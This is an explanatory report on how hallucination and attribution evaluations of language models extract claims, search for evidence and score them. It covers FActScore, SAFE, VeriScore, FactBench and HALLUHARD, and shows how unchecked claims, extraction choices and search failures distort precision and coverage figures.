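# How evaluations of hallucination and attribution handle claims they cannot check

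## What a claim-level evaluation checks and what it leaves out

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often mix true and false statements in fluent answers. Researchers call the false or unfounded statements hallucinations. To measure them in long answers, most evaluations split the answer into claims (single statements that someone could judge true or false), look for evidence on each claim, and report the share that the evidence supports. Related tests measure attribution, which is whether an answer's citations support the statements beside them.

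The resulting percentages describe only the claims that got a verdict. Many claims never get one. A filter may remove a claim before it is checked, or the checker may find nothing that settles it. A reader who sees only the final score cannot tell how many claims were left out.

### The procedure in four steps

Evaluators usually split the answer into claims, find evidence for each, give a verdict and compute a score. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with its GPT-5 models, is a convenient example because it includes the full grading prompts.

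A grading model, OpenAI o3, first reads the answer and lists its factual claims. In OpenAI's example, two sentences about Barack Obama become six claims, including that he is an attorney and that he served as president from 2009 to 2017. OpenAI instructs o3 to list only claims relevant to the question, to skip anything imaginative, such as a line from a story, and to replace pronouns with names so that each claim stands alone. Another instance of o3 then checks the claims in batches of ten, searching the web at most three times per claim. It marks each claim true or false, or unsure if the claim is ambiguous or the evidence is inconclusive. The score is an error rate over claims.

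An evaluation can also count errors by answer instead of by claim. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from a separate test on prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, reports errors in 4.5% of claims for gpt-5-thinking and 12.7% for o3. The gap is much wider for the share of answers with at least one major error, which is 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking and 22.0% for o3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also scores whole answers. It uses conversations that users had flagged as containing errors, and warns that the resulting rates are far higher than in everyday use.

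The verdicts can also be wrong. In the ChatGPT test, people who independently judged the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time, though OpenAI concluded from the disagreements that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. Some newer checkers also skip the search for some claims. In *EAVer* (2026), the checking model rates its own confidence in each claim. If its confidence is high for every claim about an entity, it gives its verdicts without searching. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in an evaluator called FaStFact. A "supported" label from such a system may rest on the checker's memory rather than on a document.

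### FActScore

The procedure took its familiar form in 2023. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed scoring a text by its "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit: 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. For an answer *y* and a knowledge source *C*, the score is

f(y) = (atomic facts in y that C supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

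and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts that the model answers. Refusals drop out. The definition refers to support from a chosen source, and Min and colleagues deliberately avoided any appeal to truth in general. It rests on three assumptions: that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not conflict with itself.

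FActScore checks biographies against Wikipedia because they fit those assumptions fairly well. The study used 183 people with Wikipedia pages, and three systems wrote a biography of each. Human annotators found that Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from PerplexityAI, which had a search engine. The sampling made checking unusually easy because every biography came with a page known in advance to be about the right person, whereas an evaluator that takes questions on any subject may not have such a page.

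Some facts still went unchecked, because annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant to the prompt and skip validating it. For PerplexityAI, they marked 14.8% of the total as irrelevant, 64.9% as supported and 11.1% as not supported. Refusals make up the rest. The published score of 71.5% can be reproduced only by including the irrelevant facts in the denominator. Without them, the same labels give 85%.

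The label "Not supported" also covered two situations. When the authors sorted 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts, 13 contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven depended on reading the whole page, often because the page didn't mention something one would expect it to, such as an actor's gifts to charity. An omission is weaker evidence against a claim than a contradiction, but a two-label scheme marks both as "Not supported".

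*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes how later evaluators extended the method beyond biographies. SAFE (2024) checks claims through web search. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also uses search, but it extracts only verifiable claims and defines three verdicts based on the evidence for each part of a claim. A claim is supported when the evidence supports every part and contradicts none. It is contradicted when the evidence contradicts at least one part and nothing supports that part. It is inconclusive when the evidence on at least one part is missing or conflicting.

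### True, verifiable, supported, attributed

It is easy to confuse whether a claim is true, verifiable, supported by the evidence found, or attributed to a source. In an invented example, a model writes that the Harrow Lane library opened on 4 March 1912 and links to a web page about the town's architecture. The claim is true, and a newspaper in the county archive reported the opening that day. It is also verifiable, because it is specific and a public record could settle it. But the checker's web search does not reach the archive, so the evidence found does not support the claim and the verdict is inconclusive. The claim is attributed to the linked page, but that page gives no opening date. If the archive burned down and no other record survived, the claim would still be true but no longer verifiable. If the model had instead copied a wrong date from a tourist site, the claim could be attributed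 and supported but false.

In practice, whether a claim is grounded often differs from whether it is true. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 230 real financial requests and checked whether each claim was backed by the agent's own record of searches and calculations. It also checked whether the evidence, including outside sources where the record fell short, confirmed or refuted the claim. It counted a claim as hallucinated only when the record did not back it and the evidence refuted it. GPT-6 Astra hallucinated in 0.9% of its responses, but 14.78% of its claims were correct with nothing in the record to back them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running on an agent program called Pi, hallucinated in 41.7% of its responses, while only 1.48% of its claims were correct but ungrounded. A test of grounding and a test of truth would therefore tend to favor different models.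 *AgenticFinBench* also counts a claim as grounded if it repeats a wrong figure from a tool, and does not count a claim as hallucinated if the auditor can neither confirm nor refute it.

A claim judged "supported" can still be false. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted and found five wrong. All five were close to correct. For example, one answer gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute, while the guideline gives 170. The sample overrepresented claims on which two automatic judges had disagreed. After correcting for this, the estimated error rate among accepted claims was 3.2%.

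Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI had put citations on 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a citation was almost no help in judging whether a sentence was right.

### Five reasons a claim goes unchecked

A statement can leave the evaluation without a verdict for any of these reasons:

- It is not factual. Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, sort the contents of an answer by type and never send questions, instructions or disclaimers for checking.
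- It is too vague. One claim in the *VeriScore* tests had a group of archaeologists unearthing Roman weapons near the Colosseum on a hot summer afternoon, with no year and no names.
- No public evidence exists. A private conversation may have happened exactly as described and left no trace.
- Evidence exists and the checker does not find it. Song and colleagues met a claim that Google's Angular software supports a certain programming technique. The search snippets did not mention that Google maintains Angular; a notice at the foot of the full web page did.
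- Nobody sent it for checking. OpenAI's grader lists only claims relevant to the prompt, so a false aside on another subject may never reach the fact-checker.

The first three cases depend on the statement and what the public record contains, while the last two depend on the checker and would be less common with a better one. The evaluation loses nothing by leaving out non-factual statements, because they are not claims. In the other four cases, a factual claim goes without a verdict.

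An extractor can make a claim vague enough that the checker wrongly marks it false. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which a guest's support for government regulations clashed with the host's views. The sentence is specific enough, but an extractor might reduce it to "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker could then find that he opposes regulation of something else and return "false".

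The absence of public evidence is even harder to recognise. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a prompt from *FactBench* that asks a model to judge whether a claim is verifiable from its wording alone. This can catch vague claims and opinions, but not a precise, objective claim about something nobody recorded. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) shows how common such claims can be. The study compared an AI-written autobiography, day by day, with the documented record of the life it describes. Of 366 days, 354 failed verification, but the record contradicted only 19. Its author calls only those 19 "fabricated", since an uncorroborated scene may have happened without being recorded.

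A checker marks a claim inconclusive both when nobody recorded the fact and when the search missed the record. Song and colleagues tried to separate these cases by rechecking 15 inconclusive claims by hand. Two were too vague to verify, and reading a full web page settled one. Further searching on the other 12 found only one weak contradiction. The sample is small, but it suggests that a little more effort would not have settled most of the claims. For the 11 that remained open, nobody can say whether the evidence doesn't exist or the search failed to find it.

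Claims that nobody sends for checking can leave even less of a trace. *One note in three* (2026) audited AI scribes, programs that draft doctors' notes. A model proposed possible errors in the notes, filtered them for importance, and sent those that passed to a verification panel. Errors that called for judgement, such as omissions, survived the panel at a fifth to a seventh of the rate of the most easily verified kind. The audit does not give the filter's pass rate for each kind of error, so part of that difference may have come from the filter.

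### Verification coverage

Verification coverage is the share of all factual claims in the output that the evaluator labels as supported or contradicted. The denominator includes claims the evaluator never extracted, so coverage is harder to measure than it looks, because someone has to count the claims that were filtered out. Several other quantities are also called "coverage" or are easily confused with it.

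| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Verification coverage | Share of all factual claims in the output that end as supported or contradicted |
| Coverage of extraction | Share of the output's verifiable content that the extracted claims capture |
| Index coverage | Share of real sources that the checker's database contains |
| Content recall | Share of the relevant facts that the answer states correctly |
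| Answer rate | Share of questions that the model attempts |
| Share of statements cited | Share of statements that carry a citation |

Metropolitansky and Larson use "coverage" for extraction. Min and colleagues use it both for how much information Wikipedia has about people, which is close to index coverage, and for content recall. Content recall has a smaller literature of its own, according to *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), while most work on long answers measures precision. Answer rate, which was 85.8% for ChatGPT and 99.5% for InstructGPT on the biography prompts in *FActScore*, doesn't measure how many of a model's claims can be checked.

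Mixing these quantities can produce a false result. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a study of AI code review, withdrew a comparison for this reason. It had compared one system's rate of 122 out of 178 claims with another's 87 out of 94 and reported a highly significant difference. The first rate was the share of claims that passed a verification stage inside the reviewing system, and the second was the share on which a separate scorer gave a verdict, so the paper concluded that "coverage cannot be placed in one column".

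Precision on checked claims is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of supported and contradicted claims. Evaluations should report coverage alongside it. To see why, suppose two systems each make 100 factual claims.

| | System A (invented) | System B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims made | 100 | 100 |
| Extracted for checking | 70 | 90 |
| Supported | 38 | 72 |
| Contradicted | 2 | 8 |
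| Inconclusive | 30 | 10 |
| Precision on checked claims | 38/40 = 95% | 72/80 = 90% |
| Verification coverage | 40/100 = 40% | 80/100 = 80% |

A's high proportion of inconclusive verdicts, 30 out of 70 (43%), is almost the same as that of the human annotators working for Song and colleagues, who left 135 of 320 extracted claims (42%) inconclusive.

A's precision is 95%, five points higher than B's. But 60 of A's claims have no verdict, compared with 20 of B's. Half of A's 60 were never extracted, and the search was inconclusive for the other half. Which system is more accurate depends on the 80 claims without verdicts, and the counts put only loose bounds on each system's accuracy. A's precision would be 95% whether nearly all of its 60 were right or most were made up.

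## How claims are selected for checking

Selection begins when evaluators choose the prompts. It continues when an extractor, usually another language model, turns each answer into a list of claims. The checker receives only the claims that remain after both steps.

### Choosing the prompts

The prompts in *FactBench* come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues kept the opening prompts that were in English and had at least 32 characters, then narrowed them down in stages.

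| Stage | Prompts left |
|---|---|
| Distinct English opening prompts | 516,771 |
| After cleaning, mainly of anonymized and duplicate prompts | 294,333 |
| After dropping prompts that fit no topic cluster | about 152,000 |
| After keeping prompts judged verifiable | about 70,000 |
| After keeping prompts rated useful | about 4,200 |
| Final set, chosen for high hallucination scores | 1,000 |

A clustering algorithm grouped the 294,333 cleaned prompts by topic. The team dropped the 48.5% that fitted no cluster, to remove very specific requests. Llama 3 70B then judged 45.8% of the rest to be verifiable, meaning that Google results could show whether an answer was right. That left about 70,000 prompts, or 24% of the cleaned set. Two models rated these for clarity, general interest, relevance to other users, and whether a language model could reasonably answer them, which ruled out requests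 for live data. After this step, 4,200 prompts remained. Finally, the team scored chatbots' original answers to these prompts and selected 1,000 prompts whose answers had the most unsupported and inconclusive content.

This kind of benchmark is good for finding where models go wrong, but its scores are not error rates for ordinary use. The last step selects on what the benchmark measures, keeping roughly the worst quarter of the candidates. Some of the original answers were probably bad by chance, so fresh answers to the same prompts should look somewhat better, even from the same models. The earlier steps may have the opposite effect, because *FactBench* excludes nearly half of the cleaned prompts for fitting no cluster, and such prompts may concern obscure subjects with little public evidence. Nobody can correct for these effects from the published figures, because the team scored answers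 only for the 4,200.

The choice of prompts strongly affects the results. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues sorted the prompts into three tiers by the strength of the chatbot that had first answered them. The "Hard" tier contains prompts on which strong models such as GPT-4 had made errors, and the "Easy" tier contains prompts on which weak models had. According to the team's own evaluator, the evidence supported 75.65% of GPT-4o's claims on the Hard tier and 91.63% on the Easy tier. This 16-point gap is more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the four models on the Hard tier. Neither percentage describes GPT-4o's performance in general, but the benchmark can still help to compare models on the same prompts.

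### Three ways to extract claims

Once a model has answered, the extractor decides what counts as a claim. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore handle this differently.

FActScore's prompt extracts every claim, including those no one could verify. It also leaves pronouns in place, so one claim about the actor Lanny Flaherty reads "His notable film credits include The Game". This works for FActScore because it checks every claim against a page about the right person, but a search engine could not identify him from that claim alone.

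SAFE, which does use a search engine, starts from almost the same prompt and adds two steps. A language model replaces vague references with names, then judges whether each claim is relevant to the question. SAFE's developers justify the relevance check with an example answer about the Eiffel Tower that also states that the Nile is in Egypt. Models do sometimes pad their answers with true but irrelevant claims.

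SAFE's relevance check also removes claims that belong in the evaluation. Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on five texts and found that the check removed 11% of 211 claims. About 13 of the removed claims (58%) were relevant, and the others were tautologies or not claims at all. In one case, someone asked what the most beautifully decorated castles looked like inside. The reply gave a castle in Sicily as an example, and SAFE discarded its construction dates as irrelevant.

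Five texts is a small sample, and Song and colleagues were presenting a rival method. But *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found a similar weakness in a different relevance filter. Two people labeled a sample of claims without seeing the filter's decisions. Where the two agreed, their labels matched 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

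VeriScore is designed to extract only verifiable claims and has no separate relevance check. Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a description of a single event or state, with any details of time, place and identity that a reader needs to understand what it refers to. An event is a change, such as Jensen Huang founding NVIDIA in California in 1993, and a state is a standing fact, such as Westborough being a town in Worcester, Massachusetts. The extractor processes an answer one sentence at a time, using the question, up to three earlier sentences and one later sentence as context for replacing pronouns with names.

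The rule excludes advice, fiction, opinion and figures of speech such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape", which SAFE extracted from an explanation of a plant pigment. "My grandpa assembled a TV" is a harder case. Human raters complained that SAFE had extracted it, and a web search would not help check it. But it is a factual claim, so dropping it lowers verification coverage.

Song and colleagues call their rule a working definition, and some sentences are hard to fit to it. One example is the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. An extractor could split this into one claim about the victory and another about the reputation, but support for both would not show that the victory strengthened the reputation. If the claim stays whole, the checker has more to confirm and is more likely to call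 it inconclusive. VeriScore's claims from answers to everyday "explain this simply" questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's claims from biographies.

The number of verifiable claims varies greatly with the kind of text. When Song and colleagues applied the extractor to GPT-4's answers, it found 0.03 claims per sentence in creative stories, 0.92 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, 1.71 in simple explanations, 2.08 in biographies and 2.31 in continuations of non-fiction books. The stories averaged 34 sentences, so a typical story yielded about one claim. Song and colleagues take this spread as a sign that the extractor can tell factual from non-factual writing. It probably can, but an extractor that missed half the claims in every text would produce a similar spread.

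In the VeriScore paper, three raters compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's for 120 texts from eight datasets. They were asked to prefer the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. Only 26 of the 360 judgements favored SAFE, 19 of them marginally. The raters objected that SAFE extracted trivia such as "3.2 is a number" and split sentences too finely. For example, it turned one sentence about Longwood House, a museum, into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place".

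The result is lopsided, but the test was not quite fair to SAFE. Song and colleagues skipped SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, and that check might have removed some of the trivia. The raters also gave only an overall preference, so we can't tell how many good claims each list was missing.

### Measuring what an extractor misses

Metropolitansky and Larson developed a test that counts the content an extractor leaves out. Earlier tests mostly measured whether an extractor had detected that a sentence contained a factual claim, so an extractor could score well while omitting details that need checking. One of the paper's examples is the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes." One extractor might return the claims that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes. Another might return the claims that it has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes.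 Both detected a factual claim, but only checking the second list would reveal a wrong number.

The test splits each sentence into elements, or separate pieces of information. A language model labels each element as verifiable or unverifiable, then as covered or not covered by the extracted claims, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Covered by the claims | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable element | True positive | False negative: the extractor missed it |
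| Unverifiable element | False positive, if a claim states it explicitly | True negative |

An unverifiable element that the claims only imply also counts as a true negative, because the implication may be accidental. In the flag example, the list that calls the flag "iconic" has one false positive and omits both numbers. The other list has two true positives and one true negative.

Metropolitansky and Larson applied the test to answers from Microsoft Copilot. They used GPT-4o to run every extractor, including DnD, which splits and rewords sentences in a single prompt, and their own method, Claimify.

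| Extractor | Number of claims | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 56.1% | 96.9% |

VeriScore is very good at leaving out unverifiable material, as its raters had preferred, but it misses 44% of the verifiable elements. It extracted no claims from about a third of the sentences that human annotators had marked as containing a factual claim. SAFE misses far fewer verifiable elements, but it also states most of the unverifiable ones as claims.

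Claimify does well on both measures. It first removes the unverifiable parts of each sentence, then looks for ambiguity, and only then splits the sentence into claims. If it cannot resolve an ambiguity from the context, it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Suppose a sentence names two companies and credits AI with their progress in clean power and greener farming. If the surrounding text doesn't show whether each company made progress in both fields or only one, Claimify extracts nothing. This avoids checking a claim the answer never made, but it leaves the sentence unchecked.

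These figures come from the developers of the winning method and cover only one dataset. A language model also decided which elements were verifiable, and its standard may be broader than VeriScore's events and states, so some of VeriScore's apparent misses may be deliberate exclusions. But when Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 80 sentences by hand, they agreed with 97% of the coverage labels. Labeling errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 56% and 88%.

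More content goes unchecked after extraction. As the previous section reported, human annotators could settle only 58% of the claims that VeriScore extracted. If that rate and the 56% coverage applied to the same text, only about a third of its verifiable content would receive a verdict. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different texts and count slightly different things.

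### Omissions and unstable lists

Faster extractors can also miss claims. VeriScore needs around 60 model calls and searches for a typical answer, so Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, trained a small model to extract and check all the claims in one pass. Overall, it runs 6.6 times faster than VeriScore. The first author reviewed its output for 21 answers and found missing claims in about 29% of them (roughly six). Most of these lacked only a few claims, but in half of them the model had extracted claims only from the last few sentences and skipped factual content earlier in the answer.

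Three answers are too few to show how common that pattern is. A larger automatic comparison used VeriScore's lists of claims as the reference and found that VeriFastScore missed 15% of them when it worked from the evidence it would use in practice. This measures agreement with VeriScore, so it does not count claims that both systems missed. VeriScore is not always the more thorough of the two. It found no verifiable claim in an answer written as a letter in a computer data format, but VeriFastScore extracted a quotation that the letter attributed to Admiral Nimitz.

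The model behind the extractor also affects which claims are checked. *ElementCheck* tested evaluators on sentences known to contain factual claims and recorded how many received any label, even an inconclusive one. VeriScore labeled an average of 56% with GPT-5.1 and 88% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Nearly all of the difference came from scientific answers. On answers about catalysis, for example, VeriScore labeled 25% of the sentences with GPT-5.1 and 86% with DeepSeek-V3.2. The exact numbers deserve some caution, for two reasons. On the five general sets, the reported coverage is identical to the decimal place for both models, which is unlikely if each did its own extraction. The test also matched claims to sentences by similarity of wording, so a heavily reworded claim could be counted as missing.

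The list of claims can vary from run to run even when the setup is unchanged. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* scored the same answers twice with VeriScore and got identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. A single added or missing claim is enough to make two lists differ, so the share of claims that changed could be smaller than the share of lists that did. Still, part of a small difference between two models may come from the extractor.

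Extractors can also make the opposite error and let through material that is not a proper claim. The same study's two annotators judged that 24 of 300 sampled claims were not claims. For example, VeriScore had extracted the bare titles of songs by the singer Mindy Smith and marked them as supported. In *FactBench*, two annotators agreed that 82.6% of 4,467 extracted statements were verifiable and understandable on their own.

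### How extraction changes the score

All of this changes the denominator of the score. Suppose an answer contains 20 verifiable claims, of which the evidence supports 15 and contradicts 5. The answer is the same in every row below, and the checker makes no mistakes.

| What the extractor returns (invented) | Supported | Contradicted | Precision on checked claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 claims | 15 | 5 | 75% |
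| All 20, plus 10 trivial true statements | 25 | 5 | 83% |
| 12 claims, with omissions spread evenly | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| 12 claims, omitting 8 supported ones | 7 | 5 | 58% |
| 12 claims, omitting 3 supported and all 5 contradicted | 12 | 0 | 100% |

Suppose a response makes 20 claims, 15 of them true, and the extractor omits 8. The score stays at 75% if the omitted claims are true as often as the rest. Otherwise, it can be anywhere from 58% to 100%. Metropolitansky and Larson's coverage figures measure how much an extractor misses, but not whether what it misses tends to be true.

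The way claims are selected can bias a model's score, and in some cases the likely direction is clear. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a long answer tend to be less accurate, so an extractor that takes claims only from the end will probably make the model look worse than it is. Splitting one true statement into several overlapping claims makes the model look better, because it gets credit for the same statement several times.

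Precision is undefined for an answer that contains no claims, so the evaluator needs a convention for scoring it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* gives such answers a precision of zero. One of the training methods it tested, FAITH, produced a model that often replied with a single word. On a set of general instructions, that model's average precision was 0.101, but it rises to 0.781 if answers without claims are left out. The difference implies that only about 13% of the answers contained any claim to check. The same answers can therefore look almost always wrong or fairly reliable, depending on how the evaluator treats those without claims.

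The number of claims can affect a score even when precision stays the same. VeriScore's final score combines precision with a reward for the number of supported claims, up to a target. Song and colleagues set that target at the median number of claims extracted from all the models in the comparison, so adding or removing a model can change every model's score. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the same set of biographies from Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.442 with a target of 5 claims and 0.331 with a target of 29.

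## Where searching the web for evidence fails

For each extracted claim, a search-based checker writes a query, collects search results, reads some text from them, and judges the claim against that text. Any of these steps can fail, and the final label rarely shows which one did. A true claim may go without support because no page covers it, the search missed the relevant page, the checker read the wrong part, or the site refused access.

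### Queries and results

VeriScore uses the claim itself as a Google query. It gives a language model the title, link and snippet (the short extract under each search result) of up to ten results, without opening any of the pages.

Song and colleagues had people label the search results for 320 claims. The first result supported or contradicted the claim in 35.6% of cases. This rate stayed above 30% through the fifth result, ranged from 27.0% to 29.2% for the sixth to ninth, and fell to 13.3% for the tenth. Some searches may have returned fewer than ten results, which could explain part of the final drop. The rate declines slowly before that, so a checker that reads only the first two or three results may miss evidence, unless the later results mostly repeat the earlier ones.

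The search results contradicted only 9 of the 320 claims. The searches were inconclusive for another 128 claims because the results did not cover some part of the claim, and for 7 because the results conflicted.

Song and colleagues read 80 claims from GPT-4o's answers, half of which VeriScore had marked as supported. The supported claims read like sentences from an encyclopedia, and the search snippets often stated the same thing in similar words. The unsupported claims tended to connect facts that no single snippet mentioned together. For example, one claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, but no result mentioned both the stuffed tigers and the era. Another was that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a changing world, a claim that a reader could only infer from many documents.

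Searching by hand can sometimes show whether evidence is missing from the web or an automatic search failed to find it. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) checked 661 claims from ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT wrote the queries, Google returned pages, and a ranking program picked five passages for each claim. Of the 3,305 passages, 2,057 were irrelevant. Annotators could settle 439 claims from the passages, and they searched by hand for evidence on the other 222. They found that 125 of these were true and 76 were false, so the automatic search had missed existing evidence for about nine in ten of the claims it left open. They could not settle the remaining 21, which involved specialist knowledge, for example about genes, or private details such as a company's revenue.

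The choice of questions may have made the manual search unusually successful. Nearly a third of the answers in *Factcheck-Bench* were to questions that came with a relevant Wikipedia paragraph, so some evidence on the subject was certain to exist. Wang and colleagues also chose most of the answers because automatic search had supported less than a fifth of the claims in them, so the one-in-three share that needed a manual search is not a typical failure rate.

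### Subjects without a Wikipedia page

Early evaluations avoided much of this trouble by asking about people with Wikipedia pages. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) dropped that restriction and tested models on 7,917 people, places, products and other named things that users had mentioned to a chatbot. Of these, 52% had no Wikipedia page. Fifteen models described each one, and an automatic checker compared the descriptions with web pages found through Google.

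Zhao and colleagues compared eight of the models on subjects with and without Wikipedia pages, and all eight did worse on those without. They counted a description as correct only if the web pages supported every fact in it, so a description could fail because of a single true fact that the pages omitted.

Zhao and colleagues reviewed the facts that the checker had marked unsupported for 50 subjects and three models. Depending on the model, the checker was wrong about 19% to 27% of these facts. In 11% to 16% of cases the search had missed the supporting text, and in the rest the checker had misjudged the text it had. If the search misses evidence more often for subjects with few pages, part of the gap between the two groups comes from the checker.

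The benchmark also excludes the subjects that are hardest to check. Zhao and colleagues removed pages that required payment or a login, then dropped every subject with no pages left. This removed subjects documented only behind a paywall, as well as those with no documentation. The remaining subjects had about six pages each.

### Reading the whole page

Even when the search finds the right page, the snippet may omit the passage that matters. SAFE searches up to five times for each claim but, like VeriScore, it uses only snippets. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) introduces a benchmark with a judge that opens and reads the pages.

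Of the benchmark's 950 conversations, 200 are on coding and 250 each are on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines. Each starts with a prepared question, and a language model playing the user then asks two follow-up questions. The model under test must support its factual claims with in-text citations, except in the coding conversations.

The judge extracts the cited claims and runs up to five rounds of searches on each, stopping when it has enough evidence. In each round it typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF. A program then selects the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words in total. The judge uses these passages to decide whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either answer is no, the claim counts as hallucinated. If the judge cannot decide, the claim goes to another model that runs its own web search.

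Coding answers rarely have sources to cite, so a model with web search checks each response as a whole for packages, functions and installation commands that do not exist. If it finds even one, the whole response counts as hallucinated.

| Hallucination rate (%) | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
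| Claude Opus 4.5, without | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, without | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |

The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average rate of 30.2%. Both models in the table date from late 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues scored 100 conversations in each of the three cited subjects and all 200 on coding, with at most five claims per cited answer.

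The average combines the coding figure, which is a share of responses, with the other figures, which are shares of claims. Without coding, Opus 4.5 with search averages 30.6% and GPT-5.2-thinking with search 45.7%, and the gap between them grows from 8 points to 15.

Most of the errors concerned the content attributed to a source, not whether the source existed. On research questions with web search, the cited source failed the check for 6.4% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims and 7.0% of Opus 4.5's, while the content failed for 51.6% and 29.5%, respectively. In one example, a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, for the claim that the set covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time. A checker that confirmed only the title and authors would have passed this claim.

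Fan and colleagues tested their new judge against two postgraduate students on ten research answers containing about 120 claims. The judge agreed with the students' consensus on whether the source supported the claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE and 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search. The two students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

The new judge's lead over SAFE is about seven claims, all from the same ten answers, and only part of it comes from reading more text. In half of the cases where the new judge was right and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little evidence. For example, its snippets showed that a physics paper was a general review of leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, but not that it discussed the decay in the claim. In the other half, the two judges differed in how strictly they treated wording. Reading full pages probably helps, but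 this test is too small to show how much.

### Blocked pages and sources the judge cannot find

Fan and colleagues divide the number of hallucinated claims by the number of "extracted and verifiable claims". The extractor takes only statements that have a citation. It skips expressions of uncertainty and any statement it cannot match to a specific citation. The models were instructed to cite everything, but any statement they left uncited was not counted.

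The judge is instructed to record a claim as not a hallucination if the source site blocks it or fails to load, so a false claim attributed to an inaccessible page does not count against the model. If such claims stay in the denominator, each one lowers the hallucination rate. If they are excluded, as the word "verifiable" suggests, the rate covers only claims whose sources the judge could open.

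When the judge cannot find a source, it does the opposite and records a hallucination. One legal answer cited *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice* with its volume and page numbers. The judge found the court's opinion online but rejected the citation because it could not confirm those numbers, which a human reviewer found to be correct. The reviewer checked 100 legal claims and agreed with 94% of the judge's decisions about whether a source was real. They disagreed most often because a search had returned too little evidence. Incomplete citation databases cause the same kind of error.

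So a model's score can rise because a source is behind a paywall or fall because the search was poor, even though the judge lacks the evidence to decide in either case. Access problems can also exclude a whole system from an evaluation. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with web search because their judge could not open the links it returned.

### Sources that repeat or contradict one another

Several search results may go back to one original source. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the pages for a subject sometimes repeated the same information. Under VeriScore's rules, a false claim counts as "supported" if pages copy the same error and no other result contradicts it.

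Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, found many cases of this kind. They examined 100 false claims from MultiFC, a collection of claims from fact-checking websites with Google results for each. An automatic filter had found no trace of a published fact-check for any of the 100. For 40 of them, some of the results supported the claim, and in 35 of those cases the supporting results were themselves misinformation. Fact-checkers had chosen these claims partly because they were spreading, so copies were easy to find. A claim that a chatbot invents has usually not spread this way, but the problem can arise when a chatbot repeats a popular error.

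Searching the web for evidence can also fail when sources contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues traced 119 unsupported facts from two models that search the web, and attributed about 18% of them to contradictory information online. In one case, two web pages disagreed on whether the researcher Dongmei Zhang was an assistant or a deputy managing director at Microsoft Research Asia. The model repeated the "deputy" title, and the checker marked it as unsupported.

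A checker that weights every page equally has no good way to resolve conflicts between sources. For a claim about which planets have land, the search in *Factcheck-Bench* returned a Reddit discussion of how a city could exist on Neptune in a video game. The annotators had instructions to consider how reliable each source was and how many sources took each side.

### Replacing the web with Wikipedia

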